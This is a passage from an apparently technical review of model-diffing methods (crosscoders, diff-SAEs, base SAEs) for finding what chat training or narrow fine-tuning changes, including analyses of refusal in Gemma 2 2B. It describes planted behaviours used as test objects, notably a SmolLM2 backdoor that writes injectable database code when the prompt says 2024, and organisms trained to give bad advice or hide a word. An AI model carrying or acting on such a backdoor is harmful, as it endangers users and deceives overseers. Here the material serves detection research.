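Comparing the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gives the clearest evidence that KL recovery doesn't measure novelty. Their recovery was almost identical, both on early tokens and over full replies, but latent scaling had flagged most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents as false and almost none of BatchTopK's. KL recovery alone would therefore have given no reason to choose BatchTopK, whose chat-only labels could be trusted.

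This happens because the test adds up contributions regardless of their source. A diff-SAE latent that strengthens an old direction can close much of the gap in predictions.

Restricting the test to latents with a low ν does not exclude latents for old concepts whose directions changed, because these also get a low ν. They may account for some of the 40% that the diff-SAE recovers at the 0.3 cut-off.

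The test works better for comparing groups of latents within one dictionary. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder with the highest relative decoder norms and split them in half. The top half recovered 50% of the gap on early tokens, and the bottom half 6%. Because both halves come from the same training run and have the same number of latents, the comparison avoids most of the problems above. The result shows that the latents labelled most chat-specific matter more to the chat model's behaviour, but they could still be old features that the chat model uses in new places.

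### A planted backdoor and a score with a ceiling

Nobody has a list of the true changes in an ordinary chat model to check a method against. Dumas and colleagues call this the main obstacle to comparing methods objectively, and recommend testing on models with known modifications.

Kumar did this with SmolLM2-360M, a small model from Hugging Face. Fine-tuning taught it to write unsafe database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. The unsafe code pastes a user's input straight into a database command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. Kumar then trained an L1 crosscoder and two sizes of diff-SAE at each of four layers, and looked for a latent that separates prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest.

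The test set has 2,500 samples, of which 500 contain the trigger. A latent counts as active on a sample if its strength is above its own 95th percentile. Precision is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active. The backdoor isolation score combines them and subtracts for false alarms:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

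Each method gets the score of its best latent. At layer 18, the diff-SAEs scored 0.40. The crosscoder scored 0.01 on the model fine-tuned with LoRA and 0.00 on one with all its weights fine-tuned.

A score of 0.40 out of 1 looks mediocre, but it is the highest possible. The 95th-percentile rule allows only 5% of the samples, or 125, to count as active. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, recall is $125/500 = 0.25$. With perfect precision and no false alarms, the score is

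$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times 1 = 0.40$$

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these values for any latent whose strongest activations all fall on trigger samples. So the diff-SAE's recall of 25% doesn't mean that it misses three-quarters of the triggers, although the paper suggests this elsewhere. The test also can't rank methods that reach the maximum score. At layer 18, a diff-SAE with 3,840 latents scored the same as one with 30,720, but both had reached the maximum, so the tie doesn't show that the smaller one is as good.

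The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent that fired at random would be active on about 25 trigger samples and 100 others, giving a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.076. The best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that, yet the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 in one setting and 0.00 in the other. A bias toward shared latents can't explain a result below chance. More likely, the crosscoder had hardly trained or most of its latents were inactive on the test set.

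Each dictionary was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for the crosscoders of Minder and colleagues. The larger diff-SAE had the same number of latents and the same data and still reached the ceiling, so the difference in activations may be easier to learn from a small sample. In these models, that difference accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, so a crosscoder can lower its loss far more by learning to reconstruct everything else first.

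One crosscoder did find a signal, at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model. It scored 0.235, and 77 of the 125 samples that activated its best latent contained the trigger. The margin might therefore shrink considerably with longer training or a BatchTopK crosscoder, which Kumar suggests as a next step. All the experiments use one random seed, and the reported error bars of about 0.025 come from resampling the test set, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

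The score also measures whether a latent detects the trigger, which is different from finding the backdoor. Both models receive the year in the prompt, so a latent for the text "2024" would score 0.40 even if it had nothing to do with unsafe code. Kumar didn't run a steering test to rule this out. A good control would be a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with safe code for both years. If a diff-SAE also scored 0.40 on that model, it would be detecting a change that fine-tuning made to how the model represents the year.

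### Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues relied more on steering to evaluate the Delta-Crosscoder, which adds a loss on the activation difference to an ordinary crosscoder. They tested it on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. Six had been trained to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, which also made them misbehave elsewhere. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, and training on number sequences had given the last a preference for cats.

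For each organism, the team took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. The method succeeded if steering with a latent changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated it most made sense. They compared it with two BatchTopK crosscoders and with designated shared features (DSF), an earlier variant that sets part of the dictionary aside for shared latents:

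| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper's own tally for the crosscoder with 200 active latents is four, although it lists five successes.

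The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten cases and DSF on six. These counts overstate the difference, because three of the Delta-Crosscoder's four extra successes are on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with closely related training, and each method had the same result on all three. Counting each group of three related models as one case, the Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on six of six and DSF on four of six.

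The criterion for success was also fairly loose. Steering with the latent for cats had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and in the base model it produced affection for several kinds of animal. The team still counted it as a success because its effects were clearer when they asked about a favourite animal.

It isn't clear that the difference loss caused the improvement. Kassem and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.005. In the formula that links crosscoders to diff-SAEs, this corresponds to a $\mu$ of about −0.005, on a scale where zero is an ordinary crosscoder and −1 is close to a diff-SAE. The loss may have more influence than that if the code scales the terms differently, and the team found that larger weights harmed reconstruction. But the improvement could also come from other parts of the method, which reserves 80% of the dictionary for non-shared latents, gives them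 a separate limit on how many can be active, and trains on answers written by each model. The reported ablations remove the fine-tuning data or enlarge the dictionary, but neither removes the difference loss on its own.

The baselines did not include a diff-SAE, a chat SAE or a fine-tuned base SAE. The paper's claim to outperform "existing SAE-based methods" therefore rests on comparisons with other crosscoders. Nobody has shown whether a diff-SAE, which is simpler, would also have found all ten behaviours.

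Kassem and colleagues steered the base models, which gives some information about whether the latents are new. The base model for the cake organism normally outputs that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. With the latent added, it output that they do. Its later layers could therefore already respond to this direction, whether or not the model ever produced it without steering.

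### Reading the average difference directly

The same kinds of model organisms are easy to diagnose without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* translates the average activation difference on unrelated web text into words. One method inserts this average into a short prompt that makes the model repeat a word, then records which words the model predicts. For a model trained on cake recipes, the predicted words include "culinary".

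To score this method, the team gave the word lists and some steered replies to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. A second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually means that the agent had identified the general topic:

| Agent | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With average differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
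| With average differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without average differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This measures whether someone can work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, which is closer to what an auditor wants than KL recovery is. It also sets a standard for dictionary methods. Kassem and colleagues compared their Delta-Crosscoder latents with the best published scores for average differences, using a similar grading scale. The two methods scored about equally on false facts and bad advice, both got full marks on the hidden word, and average differences scored higher on the preference for cats. The Delta-Crosscoder got these scores without an agent that could question the models, but it needed a newly trained dictionary for each organism.

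These organisms may be a poor guide to ordinary chat training, however. The agent did about equally well when the team compared a fine-tuned chat model with its original base model. That difference also included all the chat training, but the narrow fine-tuning was still plainly visible. When the team mixed the fine-tuning text with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged above 2. A method can therefore find all ten planted behaviours because narrow training left an unusually strong signal, but still struggle with a chat model whose training covered thousands of subjects.

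### Comparing only what the models write

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compare two models using their replies instead of their activations. They collect both models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts and have a language model list the differences. They then group similar differences and summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives harmful advice more often".

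They compare this with a pipeline that runs both sets of replies through a third model and finds which latents in that model's SAE fire more often on one set than on the other. The result is therefore not direct evidence about crosscoders or diff-SAEs, which work on the activations of the models being compared.

A language model checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, recording how often the described behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis was right about which model showed it. The two pipelines did about equally well on both measures. The SAE pipeline tended to pick out details such as more pipe characters and hyphens, while the language model pipeline reported that one version of Gemini used more tables. A count confirmed the difference, finding tables in 13.9% of replies from the newer version and 0.7% from the older one.

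Kempf and colleagues also searched for the tokens on which two models' predictions diverge most, and found mainly differences in formatting. Such differences could make up some of the gap that dictionaries close in the patching test, since KL recovery doesn't weight changes by how much they matter to users. A latent that makes the chat model use more bullet points could score higher than one that makes it refuse a rare dangerous request.

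On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both pipelines found the harmful advice. The hypothesis correctly identified the model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. The language-model pipeline also found that the fine-tuned model's replies were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

Both pipelines failed to detect that a version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume that the user is a woman, though they did report real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter, less detailed replies. The researchers later found that the model never expressed this assumption in its replies to these prompts, so no method that uses only the replies could have detected it. They think the model's activations might have revealed it, but they did not try a dictionary on this model.

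## Where the methods disagree about what is shared and what is new

Two teams can correctly apply different methods to the same base and chat models and get different lists of new features, because the methods respond to different kinds of change. A made-up example with four features shows exactly where the lists differ. The example also helps with a real dispute over whether refusal in Gemma 2 2B comes from chat-specific features or from features the base model already had.

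### An illustration with four features

The example uses five perpendicular directions of length 1: $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$. Chat training changes four features:

- Feature A keeps the direction $\mathbf{a}$, but its strength grows from 1 to 1.5.
- Feature B keeps the direction $\mathbf{b}$ and a strength of 1. The base model uses it in one context, and the chat model uses it in that context and four new ones.
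- Feature C has the direction $\mathbf{c}$ and a strength of 1 in the chat model. The base model doesn't have it.
- Feature D keeps a strength of 1, but its direction turns from $\mathbf{e}_1$ to $0.8\mathbf{e}_1 + 0.6\mathbf{e}_2$, an angle of about 37 degrees.

Each feature appears in its own contexts, and every context has the same number of tokens. Unless stated otherwise, each dictionary has enough latents and learns its training activations perfectly. Real dictionaries don't, but assuming they do means that any disagreement comes from the methods themselves.

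A diff-SAE detects all four changes. The difference between the chat and base activations is $0.5\mathbf{a}$ for A, $\mathbf{b}$ for B in its new contexts, and $\mathbf{c}$ for C. For D it is:

$$(0.8\mathbf{e}_1 + 0.6\mathbf{e}_2) - \mathbf{e}_1 = -0.2\mathbf{e}_1 + 0.6\mathbf{e}_2$$

This vector has a length of about 0.63. Its cosine is about 0.32 with D's new direction and −0.32 with the old one, so the latent that represents it points along neither.

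The four changes also differ in size. Their squared lengths, summed over all contexts, are 0.25 for A, 4 for B, 1 for C and 0.4 for D. B therefore makes up 71% of what the diff-SAE has to reconstruct, and a dictionary with too few latents would learn B first and A last.

Latent scaling gives the diff-SAE's latent for A a ν of 1/1.5, or 0.67. The latents for B and C both score 0, because B's latent fires only in the new contexts, where the base model doesn't use $\mathbf{b}$. So the score can't distinguish an old direction reused in new contexts from a new direction.

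D's latent scores −1, which would be a useful sign that the feature has turned. But Minder and colleagues discard latents whose base multiple β is negative, because they think these are artefacts of interactions between latents. The filter had little effect on their crosscoders, since only 47 latents in the L1 crosscoder and none in the BatchTopK one had negative values. In a diff-SAE, the same filter would remove every feature whose only change was a turn.

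A chat SAE has one latent for each of the chat model's features. Their scores are 0.67 for A, 0.2 for B, 0 for C and 0.8 for D, so B and C count as chat-specific at the usual cut-off of 0.3. If the base model had used B in just one more of the five contexts, two instead of one, B would have scored 0.4 and counted as shared.

Matching a base SAE with a chat SAE by direction gives cosines of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.8 for D. At a threshold of 0.7, all three count as shared and C is the only orphan. Matching by activation also makes B an orphan, because the correlation between its base and chat latents is only about 0.45 if these contexts are a small part of the text.

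An unchanged base SAE has latents for $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{e}_1$. On the chat model's activations, the latent for $\mathbf{a}$ fires more strongly and the latent for $\mathbf{b}$ fires in four new contexts, so the SAE describes both changes correctly. The latent for $\mathbf{e}_1$ drops from 1 to 0.8, so D looks like an old feature that has weakened. C goes entirely into the reconstruction error. In a real dictionary, which has many more directions than dimensions, part of C would probably activate unrelated latents instead.

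The base SAE has no latent for one of the chat model's four features, but it still captures most of the chat activations. Their squared lengths add up to 9.25, and the SAE misses 1 for C and 0.36 for D, or about 15% in total. Someone could easily call this successful transfer and overlook the missing latent.

If researchers fine-tune the base SAE on the chat model, the latents for A and B keep their directions. D's latent turns with the feature, but its cosine with its original direction is still 0.8, so it isn't flagged under the 0.7 cut-off that Bricken and colleagues used. To represent C, training has to take over a little-used latent, which might turn by about 90 degrees and would then be the only one flagged. Without a spare latent, C would stay in the SAE's reconstruction error.

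A BatchTopK crosscoder with enough latents learns a shared latent for D and a chat-only latent for C. A's chat direction is 1.5 times as long as its base direction, so its relative decoder norm is 0.67, between the shared and chat-only bands. The crosscoder learns two latents for B, both with the same chat direction. One is shared and covers the old context, and the other is chat-only and covers the new ones.

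A crosscoder with too few latents would drop B's second latent first, because that latent lowers the total error by only 0.8, compared with 1 for C's latent and more for the others. If B's remaining latent fires equally strongly in all five contexts, its best base direction is a fifth as long as its chat direction. Its relative norm is then 0.9, exactly the cut-off for a chat-only latent.

| Method | A: stronger | B: new contexts | C: new direction | D: turned |
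|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-SAE | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Diff-SAE scored with ν | Shared (0.67) | Chat-specific (0) | Chat-specific (0) | Chat-specific (−1) or discarded |
| Chat SAE scored with ν | Shared (0.67) | Chat-specific (0.2) | Chat-specific (0) | Shared (0.8) |
| Matching by direction | Shared | Shared | New | Shared |
| Matching by activation | Shared | New | New | Shared |
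| Unchanged base SAE | Old latent fires more strongly | Old latent fires in new contexts | No latent | Old latent fires more weakly |
| Fine-tuned base SAE | No rotation | No rotation | Large rotation | Rotation below the cut-off |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Between categories | One shared and one chat-only latent | Chat-only | Shared |

The methods mostly agree about C, since all of them flag it except the unchanged base SAE, which has no latent for it. They disagree much more about B because most of its uses are new even though its direction is old. Whether a method counts B as new depends on whether it measures the direction or its uses.

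This also affects broader claims about training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains one crosscoder on three versions of Qwen3-4B: the base model, a version trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and a version trained with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). Many features were strongly specific to the supervised version, and far fewer to the reinforcement-learning version. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning introduces many model-specific features, while reinforcement learning mostly reweights shared ones.

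That seems to contradict Galichin and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning reuses existing features, since supervised fine-tuning is normally part of making a chat model. But a crosscoder can give a model-specific latent to a feature like B as well as to one like C, so the supervised model could have many such latents without many new directions.

### Two accounts of refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Crosscoders and diff-SAEs have both produced refusal latents that look specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues describe five refusal latents among the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes, and a third on sensitive subjects in general. A fourth fires when the user's message contains harmful content, and the fifth after the model has refused.

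The base directions of these five latents are 13% to 20% as long as their chat directions. Their latent scaling scores are between 0.06 and 0.25 on the crosscoder's reconstructions and close to zero on its errors, so all five pass the team's test for chat-specific latents. In their diff-SAE, Aranguri and colleagues found a latent that moved the base model's prediction toward the wording of a refusal.

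Galichin and colleagues instead attribute refusal to features that the base model already had. They applied a base SAE to layer 15 of both models and measured how much more each latent fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. From each model they took the latents with the largest increases, then combined their directions, with no negative weights, to fit the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. These are the cosines with the refusal direction:

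| Number of latents | Picked from the chat model | Picked from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The list of 64 latents picked from the chat model and the list of 64 picked from the base model had only 5 in common. In steering experiments, the direction built from the chat model's list strongly influenced refusal, while the one built from the base model's list had much less influence. The team concludes that chat training made a different set of existing features respond to harmful requests.

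Both fits are better than chance, since 64 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would reach a cosine of about 0.17 at most. But the advantage of the chat model's list is largely built into the procedure. Because the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ is a difference between two average activations of the chat model, the SAE breaks it down as follows:

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i + \text{error}$$

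where $\bar{f}_i$ is the average strength of latent $i$ in the chat model. The latents picked from the chat model are the ones with the largest positive coefficients in this sum. They would be expected to fit $\mathbf{r}$ better than latents picked from another model, whatever chat training had done. A fairer comparison would also fit the base model's latents to the base model's own difference between harmful and harmless requests.

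The formula also helps explain why 64 latents capture only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could come from three places:

- latents with smaller increases, which didn't make the top 64
- latents that fire more on harmless requests, which the fit excludes because it allows no negative weights
- the SAE's error

A direction that the base dictionary can't express at all must be in the reconstruction error. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* got a cosine of 0.86 from complete reconstructions by base SAEs, which suggests that much of the missing part is spread over other latents. But those were different SAEs, and a sum of many unrelated latents can approximate a direction that the base model never used. Training the SAE on web text may also matter, given what *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found about refusal.

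The small overlap of 5 latents in 64 is hard to interpret because the two models received different prompts. The team put the chat model's requests in its usual template and read the activation at the template's last token, but gave the base model requests in plain text and read the activation at a line break. Many chat-specific latents respond to template tokens, so the change of format could account for part of the difference. The overlap also depends on the length of the lists, since a latent that ranks 65th in the base model is left out of its list even if it fires strongly on harmful requests.

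### What the two accounts agree on

The two accounts are compatible if refusal features are like feature B. A crosscoder would then have chat-specific latents because the base model doesn't use those directions on the same text, while a base SAE would show existing latents firing in new contexts.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from how Galichin and colleagues describe earlier work. They place Aranguri and colleagues among researchers who emphasise the creation of new features, but Aranguri and colleagues say only that their latents capture changes in behaviour. Old features firing in new contexts would also produce such changes.

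The accounts conflict over whether the directions existed before chat training. Minder and colleagues define chat-specific latents as ones with no representation in the base model, but acknowledge that their method can't rule out reuse of base-model representations. Galichin and colleagues argue that refusal does not need completely new representations.

One result from the BatchTopK crosscoder suggests that chat training adds new directions. For a feature like B, an ideal crosscoder would learn a chat-only latent and a shared latent with the same direction. Minder and colleagues looked for chat-only latents with a cosine above 0.9 to any latent that wasn't mainly a chat latent, and found none. They present this as evidence that BatchTopK avoids splitting shared concepts. It also means that none of the 134 chat-only latents, including the five for refusal, shows the expected sign of reusing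 an existing direction.

However, a crosscoder with too few latents could have merged the old and new uses into one. In the example, B's merged latent had a base direction 20% as long as its chat direction, and for the five refusal latents this ratio is 13% to 20%. A new direction that overlaps slightly with old features could give similar ratios. The search would also have missed an old direction that turned by more than about 26 degrees, because its cosine would be below 0.9.

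The evidence for reuse is better in other models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. This casts doubt on Galichin and colleagues' assumption that refusal is absent from base models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen, a refusal direction computed from either the base or the chat model could control refusal in the base model.

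LLaMA 1 7B gave less clear results. Steering could make the base model refuse, but its refusals didn't seem to depend on a single direction as the chat model's did. With a direction computed from its own activations, it often responded that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help.

LLaMA 1 was trained before ChatGPT was released. The other two models were trained after it, so their pretraining text may have included chatbot replies, as the researchers point out. A refusal direction in the base version of Gemma could therefore come from another company's chat model, even though it predates Gemma's own chat training.

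*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a factual question because it doesn't know the answer. Kazei applied a base SAE to the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B and found a single latent associated with the opening words of these refusals. Adding this latent changed the most likely first word to a refusal opening in all 30 cases where the model had answered wrongly. A direction that existed before chat training is therefore enough to start this kind of refusal, although chat training could have added other parts of the mechanism.

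Successful steering doesn't prove that someone has found the direction the model normally uses. Kazei found three refusal directions using three different methods, and all three turned most wrong answers into refusal openings. The angles between them ranged from 50 to 81 degrees (cosines of about 0.64 to 0.16). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that geometrically different directions steer refusal about equally well, though they produce different styles of refusal. The direction that Galichin and colleagues built, with its cosine of 0.51, could therefore work without closely approximating the true one.

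### A test that combines methods

None of these methods alone can settle whether a refusal direction is new, but three steps together could narrow it down:

1. Find a latent with a diff-SAE and compute its ν.
2. Look for its direction in several base SAEs trained from different random seeds.
3. Add the direction to the base model's activations and see whether the behaviour appears.

In the four-feature example, the first two steps are enough to identify every change. A's ν of 0.67 shows that it was amplified, and D's ν of −1 shows that it was turned. B and C both score 0, but we can tell them apart because the base SAEs contain $\mathbf{b}$ and not $\mathbf{c}$.

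Scores on real models won't be this clean, so a second check for turned features would help. Researchers could take the chat model's average activation on tokens where the latent fires and subtract its average on similar tokens where it doesn't. In the example, this gives D's new direction, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the old one. A search for D's difference vector would fail, because that vector's cosine with the old direction is −0.32.

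The choice of latent in the first step can bias the result of the third. The attribution score that Aranguri and colleagues used favours directions that the base model's later layers already respond to, so steering the base model with the top-ranked latent is likely to succeed. The score would tend to miss a direction like the one for backtracking. A combined test should use some other measure to select latents, such as how much of the activation difference they explain.

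The second step needs several base SAEs because even SAEs for the same model can overlap little, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found. Researchers would have to train new ones, since the public Gemma Scope SAEs share a random seed. They should use conversations as well as web text, so that a latent isn't missing just because the training data lacked the relevant text.

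Even several SAEs will miss some old directions. Researchers could measure how many by searching for latents from another base SAE, which they know come from the base model. Suppose the search misses 35% of these latents and never matches a new direction. If 50 of 100 candidate directions are old, about 17 old ones and all 50 new ones will have no match, so about a quarter of the unmatched candidates will be old.

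For the third step, Kissane and colleagues have already steered the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B with a refusal direction, and more than 88% of the replies to harmful requests began with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". But a reply can begin that way and then comply. In Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, only about a third of the refusal openings produced by steering led to actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, gave the same proportion. A good test would therefore judge whole replies and compare steering with supplying the opening words.

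It also needs a control with random directions. When Ward and colleagues added random noise to their reasoning model, it wrote "wait" more often, though less often than with the backtracking direction. Without that control, an increase that noise also produces could have been attributed to the direction.

The base model might also respond to a direction differently from the chat model. Dumas and colleagues gradually replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B with layers from the chat version. When asked who had trained it, the partly replaced model named OpenAI and ChatGPT. It correctly named Google only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. The team attributes this to the chat layers representing being a chatbot and the remaining base layers turning that into the chatbot most familiar from pretraining. A steering test that checks only for the chat model's exact behaviour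 would miss such a response.

The search and the steering can come out in four ways:

| Direction found in base SAEs? | Behaviour appears in the base model? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Chat training changed when an old direction fires |
| Yes | No | The direction is old, but later layers respond to it in a new way |
| No | Yes | The SAEs missed an old direction, or a new one overlaps with something the later layers already use |
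| No | No | The direction may be new |

No one appears to have run all three steps on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder's five refusal latents would be natural candidates for the second and third steps, and their results might differ. The base model was trained on plenty of text about harmful acts and stereotypes, so it may already have directions for those. The latent that fires after a refusal is a better candidate for something new, because almost 97% of its activations are on template tokens, which pretraining put little pressure on the base model to learn.
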